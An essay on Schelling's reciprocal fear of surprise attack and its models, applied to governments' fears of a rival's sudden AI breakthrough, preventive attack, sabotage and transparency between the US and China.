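# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack and mutual transparency about sudden AI breakthroughs

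## The fear of a rival's sudden AI lead and the idea of answering it with openness

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of war in which two states both prefer peace, yet each may attack because it fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the problem and modeled it mathematically in 1958, with the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the related question of what a government would do if it believed that a rival was close to an AI breakthrough, meaning a jump in capability that others did not expect and cannot quickly match. They also ask whether that government would stay calmer if it could watch the rival's progress.

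Answering fear with openness is a Cold War idea too. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, and a similar treaty was not signed until 1992. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack, but they reached no agreement. Spy satellites, which began returning pictures in 1960, did much of what Open Skies would have done, and both governments gradually came to tolerate them.

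### Why a sudden lead would frighten a government

How safe a state feels depends on how strong it is compared with others, and AI might change that comparison quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known statement of the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. It describes superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up every kind of military invention at once. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure in one blow, but the rival would keep its nuclear weapons and could still retaliate. At the higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", even the rival's nuclear weapons would stop mattering, perhaps because AI had found the submarines and mobile launchers that carry them.

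Something close to that higher level is more commonly called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without facing unacceptable retaliation. A state would have one if it could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch any.

Part of the fear is that a rival's lead could come without warning. A navy takes years to build, and anyone with a satellite can count the ships. Some of what goes into an AI model is nearly as easy to see. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. To give a sense of scale, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 at under 10^26 operations.

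Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same compute, is much harder to see than growth in compute. If a laboratory found a way to reach last year's results with half the operations, its data centres would look the same from above. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also says that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders have misjudged even the input that leaves visible traces.

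The pace of progress adds to the worry. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to quantify this. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if this loop ran fast enough, it could put one state far ahead of the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of that year, and called for developers to slow down. At METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They tested public models, and an unreleased model is even harder for a foreign intelligence service to assess.

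In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the fear of a decisive advantage is exaggerated. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser and usually less extreme term than superintelligence. Most definitions describe a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. In Fearon's view, an attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power must find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. That takes thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, and the defender can meanwhile add decoys or hide more weapons. Fearon does not see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

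The RAND analyst Mazarr raises a different objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to turn into usable power, so no one would gain control of the world in a single moment. Amodei's account of 2026 is slightly at odds with this view, although fast progress in many small steps would still give rivals more notice than one leap.

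Fearon's argument looks strong about what AI could do to a nuclear power, but it is much less useful for predicting how frightened leaders would behave. Karl Mueller, another RAND analyst writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that in matters of war and peace, the true rate of progress matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. A president who wrongly thinks that a rival will soon be able to disarm the country has the same motive to act as one who is right. Mazarr, despite his doubts about sudden leaps, also grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

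### Racing, sabotage and attack

The least dramatic thing a frightened government can do is race harder, with more money, more chips and fewer restrictions on its own companies. This does harm even if neither side attacks. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety and security, and that commercial AI companies already do so. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to fall behind. Racing harder also frightens the rival government, which takes the effort as proof that it was right to worry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is itself a serious security risk when it rests on the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming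 and lasting advantage.

A second option is sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues start their list of methods with spying, since a saboteur needs to know what to target. An insider might then tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. If quiet methods failed, a government could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants.

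"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, because no state would try to seize dominance if it knew that rivals would wreck its project first. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Mazarr thinks it would be dangerously unstable, because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

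The third option is armed attack, for instance with missiles against data centres, chip factories or power stations. Preemptive and preventive attacks are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, as when an air force sees enemy bombers being loaded and hits their airfields that night. It attacks preventively when it expects the other side to become much stronger later and would rather fight now. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. That would have been a preventive attack, because China did not yet have nuclear weapons to attack anyone with.

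Most of the worry about AI is about preventive attack. Mueller calls this the pathway to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and he uses the term broadly enough to include cyberattacks and sabotage. The state that is behind might be tempted to strike, but so might a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash consider both motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: securing the advantages of AGI and denying them to a rival. Schelling's model, by contrast, is about preemption, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to AI. The two fears can still overlap. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear first strike unlikely, and worries more about "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war", which any apparent gain in first-strike ability would make worse.

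Large attacks of this kind may not be practical. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that is behind might also do nothing violent. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe experts who see the contest as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage soon. So far, the fear that a sudden AI lead might cause a war rests mostly on what governments might come to think later.

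### Who leads at the end of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased models that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

American companies lead in AI. The best publicly available model on 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored as well as a Claude model from 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. These two figures can't establish a trend, because the first describes a single date and the second is an average over several years. Chinese companies also have far less compute. Epoch AI's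 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they have released.

Raschka's 93 days run from one public release to another, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An official in Beijing who fears a sudden American lead needs to know how far ahead those unreleased models are. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or training on the outputs of American models. A count of months is therefore little help to an official in Washington who wants to predict how the gap would change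 if American companies slowed down.

### Openness as an answer

A transparency measure is any arrangement, agreed or merely tolerated, by which one side lets another see its capabilities or activities. Two rival companies provided a small example in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing how well successive OpenAI models could compress text after the first stage of their training, a standard measure of progress. In December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve. He remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

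Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific declaration or promise is true. For example, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the number its owner declared. A published curve becomes verified evidence only after someone has checked the figures behind it.

The argument for openness is that uncertainty about a rival is itself dangerous. Writing about safety testing, Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if neither government knows what precautions the other takes, leaders in both will understandably assume that the other side has abandoned caution in order to win. He considers trust between them unrealistic and instead wants them to talk in enough technical detail that each can judge how seriously the other takes a danger. The two governments have agreed to open a dialogue on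 AI. Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection, applies similar reasoning to capabilities. She thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI, and she would accept a faster race if it were also more transparent. Brundage would not, because he regards the speed as dangerous in itself, but one can accept Kreps's point about ambiguity without accepting a faster race.

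Some people also support visibility because it would make threats work better. A state prepared to sabotage dangerous AI projects needs to know which ones are dangerous, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections partly so that it will leave alone data centres that only run consumer services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise makes "sufficient visibility" on each side a condition of stability in a standoff built on sabotage. Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, with Washington supporting its promise by being open about its own posture. Although these writers disagree about much else, they all want rivals to see more of each other.

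The arguments for openness could all be wrong about some cases. Seeing inside a rival's laboratory is reassuring if the rival is level or behind, but if the rival is a year ahead, it might create the reason to attack that openness was supposed to remove. Inspectors who learn which buildings matter also learn which ones to bomb, and a company that explains how it made a discovery helps its competitors repeat it. Mueller adds that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions. The question is therefore under what conditions letting a rival see your progress makes both sides safer.

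## Schelling's model of how mutual fear can lead to attack

Whether it is safer to let a rival see more depends on how fear leads to an attack. Schelling (1958) tried to work this out mathematically in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which he wrote at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The paper became chapter 9 of his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). Surprise attack was a topical worry at the time. In November 1957 the head of the US Strategic Air Command had announced that a third of his force was on alert, and in April 1958 the Soviet government publicly protested American bomber flights.

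The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think the householder expects him to shoot. Each can go on guessing about the other's guesses, and Schelling ends the chain with "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Two business partners can be in the same position if each is slightly tempted to run off with the joint funds and suspects the other of planning to.

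Schelling wanted to know whether this spiral could happen between rational people whose initial temptations were too small to cause an attack by themselves. He first tried listing the probabilities. Let P₁ be the chance that the other side really wants to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks you do, P₃ the chance that it thinks you think it does, and so on. The chance of being attacked would be 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows with every term. He dropped this approach because each term is a new guess, unconnected to the one before, and people run out of patience or brainpower after a few.

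### A game with known risks

He started again with a game in which two sides each choose whether to attack. The numbers below are the payoffs for each outcome, with side 1's first.

| | Side 2 attacks | Side 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **Side 1 holds back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker, a payoff Schelling calls h, and −0.5 to the victim. If both attack at once, neither has the advantage of surprise and each gets 0. Since peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, neither side has any basic reason to start a war. But a side that was sure the other would attack should attack too, because 0 is better than −0.5. Joint attack is therefore also an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

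Schelling deals with this by assuming that if both sides can see that peace is the best outcome for both, they will choose it. He thinks this is a fairly modest demand on their rationality, though he admits that the assumption is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

He then introduces fear by giving each side some probability, P, of attacking even when it has chosen to hold back. The cause could be irrationality, an accident that sends the bombers off, or a secret liking for war greater than the table shows. Both sides know both probabilities, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do in response to them.

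Suppose P is 0.2 for each side. If both choose peace, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance that peace follows. The two chances of a one-sided attack cancel out because each side is as likely to be the attacker as the victim, so choosing peace is worth 0.64. If side 1 attacks instead, it achieves surprise with probability 0.8 and gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so peace is still better. The next table shows the same calculation for riskier pairs, each time assuming that the other side chooses to hold back.

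| Chance of irrational attack | Side 1: peace or attack | Side 2: peace or attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on each side | 0.64 or 0.40 | 0.64 or 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.2 for side 1, 0.8 for side 2 | −0.14 or 0.10 | 0.46 or 0.40 | Both attack |
| 0.8 on each side | 0.04 or 0.10 | 0.04 or 0.10 | Both attack |

In the middle row, Side 2 is dangerous, but when it is thinking clearly it wants peace, since 0.46 is more than 0.40. Side 1 is too afraid of Side 2 to wait, so it attacks. Side 2 can work this out, so it attacks as well, and both sides are acting in self-defence. In the bottom row, both sides attack and get 0, although holding back would have given each 0.04.

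A little algebra gives the dividing line. If you hold back, you get 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P, where P is the other side's risk. If you attack, you get h with probability 1 − P and otherwise 0. Holding back is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h,

which simplifies to P < 1 − h. With h at 0.5, peace survives as long as neither side's risk reaches 0.5. Your own P drops out of the comparison, because it only matters how dangerous the other side is. A bigger prize for surprise lowers the limit: at h = 0.9, even a known one-in-ten chance of irrational attack is enough to start a war.

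### Why calculated fear does not spiral

In Schelling's model, when calculating players know the risks, mutual fear either leaves the chance of attack unchanged or makes attack certain. At P = 0.2 on each side, the chance that a given side attacks stays at 0.2, even after each considers the other's fear and the other's fear of its own fear. At P = 0.8, both sides attack for certain. There is no range in between where a 20% danger grows to 30% and then to 40% as each side thinks about the other. Yet people often cite Schelling as having shown that suspicion keeps growing until it causes a war.

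The outcome also depends only on the larger of the two risks. If one side's P is over the limit, war follows whether the other's is zero or close to 1. If both are under the limit, their exact sizes don't affect what either side chooses.

Schelling checked this with a version in which the two sides take turns, each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think". Risks now add up over time, so if the other side has a 5% chance of attacking irrationally at each turn, its chance of doing so at some point is 49% over 13 turns and 51% over 14. With h at 0.5, whoever moves first should attack at once if the other side has at least 14 turns ahead. But this is the same threshold as before. When he held the total risk fixed and divided it among more turns, the number of turns made no difference.

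If the householder and the burglar both know how likely the other is to shoot out of sheer preference, they don't need to reason any further. Either that likelihood is high enough to make one of them shoot, or both can see that it isn't. Schelling adds that if they could talk briefly and confirm that they understood each other, neither would have a reason to cheat on an informal agreement not to shoot.

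This tidy result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Real governments don't know each other's P, let alone that the other government knows theirs.

### Two ways in which fear does feed on itself

Schelling restores the spiral by letting fear change the *probability* of an attack, whereas in the earlier game it could only change a decision. The simplest way to do this is through nervousness. Suppose the householder and the burglar each have a less steady trigger finger the more they expect to be shot. The burglar sees the householder's hand shaking and becomes more nervous, and the householder notices and becomes more nervous in turn. The chance that one of them fires keeps rising, even though neither has decided to shoot.

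Fear can make a government more likely to attack even if its members are all calm and perfectly rational. Schelling imagines a body that votes on whether to attack, whose members need different amounts of evidence before they will vote yes. As the apparent danger grows, more of them are ready to do so. If chance also plays a part, for example in who turns up on the day, the probability of a majority rises gradually with the danger. However, Schelling also notes that the householder has less reason to shoot if he knows the burglar's ammunition might be wet.

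The other route is an imperfect warning system, and it matters more for states. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. Better equipment reduces both errors, but with given equipment the crew can only trade one for the other. If the crew acts on weaker evidence, it will catch more real attacks but also respond to more seagulls.

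Schelling defines the system's reliability, R, as the probability that it will catch a real attack. B, the probability that a false alarm will lead to an attack, rises with R, so he writes B = f(R). The total probability that a side attacks when it should not is P = A + B − AB, where A is the old risk of irrational attack. Subtracting AB avoids counting the same attack twice. If A and B are both 0.05, for instance, P is 0.0975.

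Each government now chooses how sensitive to make its system. If it thinks an attack unlikely, it should insist on strong evidence. If it thinks an attack quite likely, it should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching the real thing. Using the subscripts 1 and 2 for the two sides, and f′ for the number of extra false alarms that come with a small gain in reliability, side 1 does best where

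f′(R₁) = P₂h(1 − B₁) ÷ {(1 − P₂)[1 − h(1 − R₂)] − P₂h(1 − R₁)}.

The right-hand side is the rate at which side 1 should be willing to accept more false alarms in exchange for a little more reliability. When P₂ goes up, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the acceptable rate rises and side 1 turns up the sensitivity. That raises B₁ and therefore P₁, which is the danger side 2 sees, so side 2 has the same reason to turn up its own. Neither side is irrational or wants a war. As the bottom of the fraction approaches zero, the acceptable rate rises steeply, and at zero side 1 no longer prefers peace.

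### The multiplier and when it settles down

How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let s₁ be the amount that side 1 adds to its own false-alarm risk for each point that side 2 adds, and s₂ the reverse. Suppose both are 0.5, and a change in side 1's instructions to its radar crews adds one percentage point to its risk. Side 2 responds with half a point, side 1 adds another quarter, and the rounds get smaller until side 1 has added about 1.33 points in all. The total is the original disturbance multiplied by

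1 ÷ (1 − s₁s₂).

With s₁ and s₂ at 0.9, the multiplier is about 5.3, so the same one-point disturbance grows to more than five points. An equilibrium in Schelling's second model is stable if the two sides' reactions to each other die away after a disturbance. This happens only if s₁s₂ is less than 1. Above 1, each round of reactions is larger than the last.

When one side becomes jumpier, the other does not always become jumpier too. A jumpy rival is also harder to surprise, and an accidental attack is a worse mistake against an alert enemy than against an unprepared one. If this effect is strong enough, side 1 should respond to a jumpier rival by becoming more careful.

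Even a stable equilibrium is a poor result for both sides, because each makes itself safer against surprise and ignores the danger that its false alarms create for the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leads to an outcome that both like less than one they could have agreed on. If the two sides had equal risks of irrational attack and had to adopt identical systems, the best agreement in the model would be to have no warning systems, because there could then be no false alarms.

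That bargain would require surprise to be worth less than peace. Schelling adds one more quantity to show why, the chance Q that a surprise attack actually succeeds. In the first matrix an attack on a side that held back always succeeded. If it succeeds only with probability Q, its expected value is Qh. When the two sides have the same Q, the condition for peace becomes

P < 1 − Qh.

Two sides with h = 1.2 would rather win a war than live in peace. If surprise is certain to work, Q is 1 and the right-hand side is −0.2. No probability is below that, so each side is always tempted to attack. If surprise works only half the time, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and peace holds as long as P stays below 0.4, even though both sides would still rather win a war. In the warning model, Q is 1 − R, the chance that the defender's system misses the attack. When h is above 1, abolishing all warning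 would therefore bring back the temptation to strike.

### Schelling's remedies

Both sides could agree to be less quick to attack, but such an agreement is hard to enforce. The sensitivity of the system depends on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency, which inspectors can't observe by looking at a radar station. If one side breaks the agreement, the other may not find out until it is attacked.

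Schelling therefore prefers to change things that each side can see, such as a state's own ability to achieve surprise. In the original matrix, suppose side 2 has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally and side 1 has a 0.2 chance. Side 1 gets 0.12 from holding back and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks, side 2 anticipates this, and both end up with 0. Now suppose side 1's forces visibly cannot achieve surprise. Attacking would gain it nothing, while holding back is worth 0.08, so it holds back. Side 2 knows that it will, and both are better off, even though side 1 has weakened itself against the more dangerous opponent.

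Schelling also argues that if your rival can't afford good radar, it may be in your interest to pay for it. He compares the two sides to partners who distrust each other and each keep their own padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both have one. A rival with better equipment is harder to surprise and can also wait longer before reacting to a possible false alarm, such as a seagull on the radar. In the next chapter, he counts Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal among the measures against surprise attack.

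Better warning does not always help. Schelling cautions that some "innovations" which reduce false alarms at every level of reliability could still leave the two sides with more false alarms than before. He ties this to the marginal cost of reliability, meaning the extra false alarms that come with each further gain in detection. Suppose a new radar produces half as many false alarms at any given setting. If raising its sensitivity now adds few false alarms, the crew may raise it so far that they get more false alarms than they did with the old radar, and the other side then faces a more easily alarmed neighbour.

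Two countries that could otherwise safely relax towards each other may be unable to because each is also watching a third. Schelling's example is a pair of armed watchmen in the same dark building, who have to be ready for burglars and may shoot each other. They would both be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to fire. He also mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on a worse possibility, in which the third party deliberately provokes a war between the other two with an act that either might blame on the other.

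### Where the idea of stability came from

Strategists later made "stability" one of the main terms of nuclear policy. Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that it has for decades been presented as both the goal and the achievement of American nuclear strategy, with Schelling as its originator. Schelling's idea can easily be read as a deduction from the logic of deterrence between rational players.

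Schelling's mathematics suggests a source in economics instead. He trained as a Keynesian in the late 1940s, building models of national income, and published a textbook on the subject in 1951. The multiplier in his model of surprise attack works much like the Keynesian one, in which one person's extra spending becomes another person's income, and that person spends some of it in turn. If people spend only part of what they receive, the rounds shrink towards a new resting point. He had drawn such resting points as the crossing of two curves, and had used the angle at which they cross to test whether the economy would return there after a shock. In the second half of the 1958 paper he applies the same test to two nervous air forces. He also warns that the matrix game's idea of stability, in which each side anticipates the other's choice and still prefers peace, is not relevant to this second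 model.

Schelling's stability result assumes that each government responds to the other's current behaviour without trying to outguess it, as people in an economic model of this type respond to the prices and incomes they observe. He shows that cleverer governments, who know each other's equipment but can't see how it is set, might arrive at the same point. However, he doesn't estimate s₁ or s₂ for the United States and the Soviet Union, so we can't use the model to determine whether their relationship was stable.

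Other strategists soon applied the word "stability" to policies they already favoured, especially protecting the forces that would retaliate after an attack. Schelling's paper had hardly discussed protecting those forces, and most of his RAND colleagues would have been appalled by the idea of scrapping warning systems. Gavin complained in an interview with the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that people often invoke strategic stability without defining it clearly. He also criticised the simplified historical lessons about surprise attack and inadvertent war that shaped the theory.

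### What happens when the risks are private

Later economists returned to a question Schelling had set aside: what happens when the two sides do not know each other's risks. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d, and one that builds alone gains a small amount, μ. Building costs c, and each government knows its own cost but not the other's. Nearly all types of government would most prefer that neither build. A few have a cost below μ and will build whatever their rival does.

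Those few can be enough to make everyone build. If d = 1, μ = 0.01 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, about 1.1% of possible governments will certainly build. Knowing this, governments with slightly higher costs will prefer to build too, which raises the share to 2.3%. The same reasoning then raises it to 3.7%, and so on until it reaches 100%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however small μ is, whenever F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible governments with a cost of c or less. If low-cost governments are rare enough, the condition fails and the process can stop partway.

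Schelling could not derive this spiral from calculating players. It arises here because the danger is no longer one known number. Each government has to allow for a range of possible rivals, each slightly more frightened than the last. The most useful finding for the question of openness is that the spiral needs distrust in both directions. It cannot take hold if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other does, and so on.

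Talking can also help, even when nobody can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which governments that are fairly, but not extremely, inclined to arm admit it. These governments care most about matching the other side's choice, so they accept a greater risk that the rival will arm in exchange for knowing what it will do. The most aggressive governments still claim to be peaceful, but they are rare. Since the fairly aggressive ones have identified themselves, a peaceful government that hears a friendly message has good reason to believe it. The chance of an arms race falls from 1 to nearly 0.

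Baliga and Sjöström say, however, that talk cannot solve the problem if the underlying cause is a faulty warning system, since a sincere message does not stop a radar from misidentifying a seagull as a bomber. Their result also does not apply if striking first is so advantageous that a government would do it even against a rival it believed to be peaceful.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, took on Schelling's other convenient assumption, that two sides who both prefer peace will manage to choose it. They separate two reasons for attacking. The predatory motive is what you would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is what you would save by attacking an opponent who is about to attack you. When both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive decides whether peace can last. If each has a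 slightly different private estimate, the preemptive motive counts too. In the symmetric case, peace then requires

F + W − S < V,

where F is the value of striking first, W of fighting after both strike at once, S of being the victim, and V of lasting peace.

With Schelling's own numbers (V = 1, F = 0.5, W = 0 and S = −0.5), the left-hand side is exactly 1. His example looked comfortably safe as long as irrational attacks were fairly unlikely, but it is right at the threshold for attack once the two sides are even slightly unsure that they see the situation alike. Any larger advantage from surprise would then lead to attack, even if neither side ever attacked irrationally. I'd therefore give his "no spiral" result less weight than his warning model, because the result holds only if everyone knows everything relevant and knows that everyone else does.

 

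More accurate information does not remove this problem by itself. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that the preemptive motive still matters even when each side's private estimate is almost perfect, because each side remains unsure what the other has concluded. A government that secretly studies its rival may become very well informed without making the rival less nervous.

In their model, more weapons do not always improve deterrence. They make war worse for an attacker, which weakens the predatory motive, but they also make it worse to be caught unprepared, which can strengthen the preemptive motive. They find that extremely destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs will typically keep the peace, while intermediate ones such as semi-automatic guns may undermine it. Unequal arsenals can be safer than equal ones, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to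 gain by striking first, as long as the weaker side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. The version published in 2010, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, keeps these findings.

A more recent model, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, builds on a different part of Schelling's work. Two states are in a crisis over something that neither values enough to launch a deliberate nuclear first strike, but they may still fight a conventional war over it that could turn nuclear. The danger of escalation depends partly on the forces the two states build and how they use them, whereas P in Schelling's matrix is fixed for each side.

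### How often frightened states strike first

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that mutual fear does not easily cause war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, Dan Reiter (1995) examined the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 and counted only three preemptive ones: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

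Game Theory 101's course page *Preemptive War* gives an explanation from bargaining theory: preemptive wars happen when the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of war, which is rare. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a territory worth 1, war would cost each 0.2, and striking first would add 0.1 to a state's chance of winning. Each expects 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4 from attacking first, so any division that gives both at least 0.4 is better than war. If striking first added 0.25 instead, each would expect 0.55, and no division could satisfy both. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of acceptable deals, so they can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

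Reiter's count is largely consistent with Schelling's first model, in which fear makes no difference until a threshold is crossed. It suggests that states have usually been below the threshold, perhaps because attacking first also loses them allies and sympathy, which lowers h. The count is stronger evidence against the view that the spiral is strong and common. But it includes only wars, so it leaves out crises in which both sides came close to striking and then stopped. It also contains no war between two states with large nuclear arsenals, the case Schelling cared about most, in which a single war would make the average irrelevant.

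How common preemption looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the Manhattan Project as a "preemptive race" against a supposed German programme, and it includes Israel's strike on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. Such a broad definition makes preemption look much more common. But the Manhattan Project was a programme to build the first atomic bombs, not an attack, and Israel's motive at Osirak was preventive, a motive that Schelling's matrix does not include.

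## How an AI breakthrough differs from a surprise attack

Bombers do their damage when they arrive, but an AI breakthrough does not by itself destroy anything. When a laboratory learns to build a much better model, its rivals still have every weapon they had the day before, but they are less confident about their position next year. The corresponding danger is mostly preventive attack, in which a rival strikes now because it fears being weaker later, so Schelling's model fits only in part.

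### Three kinds of breakthrough

The word "breakthrough" can mean an unexpected discovery, such as a training method that gets far more capability from the same chips. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that a large algorithmic discovery could catch China unawares, though he would find this surprising because AI progress has been fairly steady. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank known as IAPS.)

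A breakthrough can also surprise rivals by its speed. They may know that a laboratory is improving its models and still misjudge how fast, because AI systems have begun to do the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes loops in which AI improves its own algorithms, then the chips it runs on, then the factories that make the chips. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing over ten times faster.

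Finally, a state may unexpectedly use a capability it already has. Rendall and colleagues give the example of a government that enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. This case is the closest to Schelling's surprise attack, because there is an attack and the victim may get no warning.

Suppose a company set 10,000 AI agents to work on a famous mathematical problem and they found a proof in 88 hours. That would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent running nonstop. A foreign intelligence service that checked on the company once a week could miss the entire effort.

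Such a discovery would come with almost no outward warning, but power might not shift as quickly. A computer could check the proof, so it would be complete as soon as the agents found it, whereas a new weapon has to be manufactured and tested, and then work against an enemy who adapts.

### Fighting now because the future looks worse

In Schelling's matrix, each side worries about what the other might do tonight. If both were certain that no irrational attack was coming, and both valued peace more than a successful surprise attack, they would have nothing to fear. A state facing a rival's AI breakthrough might be equally certain that the rival won't attack tonight and still have a reason to attack, because it expects to be at the rival's mercy later.

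In what theorists of war call a commitment problem, a state that is about to become stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong.

This can cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 this year and 10 over all later years. If they split it evenly and permanently, each gets 5.5. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything but will lose 2 whether it wins or not, so each expects 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. Both prefer the split.

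Now suppose that one of them is about to make an AI breakthrough that will cut the other's chance of winning a later war to 10%. Fighting later would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to the other state, so it would not fight, and the rising state could keep all 10. The most the rising state can hand over before the breakthrough is this year's 1. Attacking now is worth 3.5 to the other state, so it does better by attacking, although both would be better off with an even split that lasted.

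Both states know all the numbers in this example, so a short, honest conversation would not solve their problem as it could for Schelling's householder and burglar. Seeing more of the rival's laboratories would help the weaker state only if it learned that the coming shift was smaller or slower than it had feared, or if the two states could use that access to enforce a limit on the shift.

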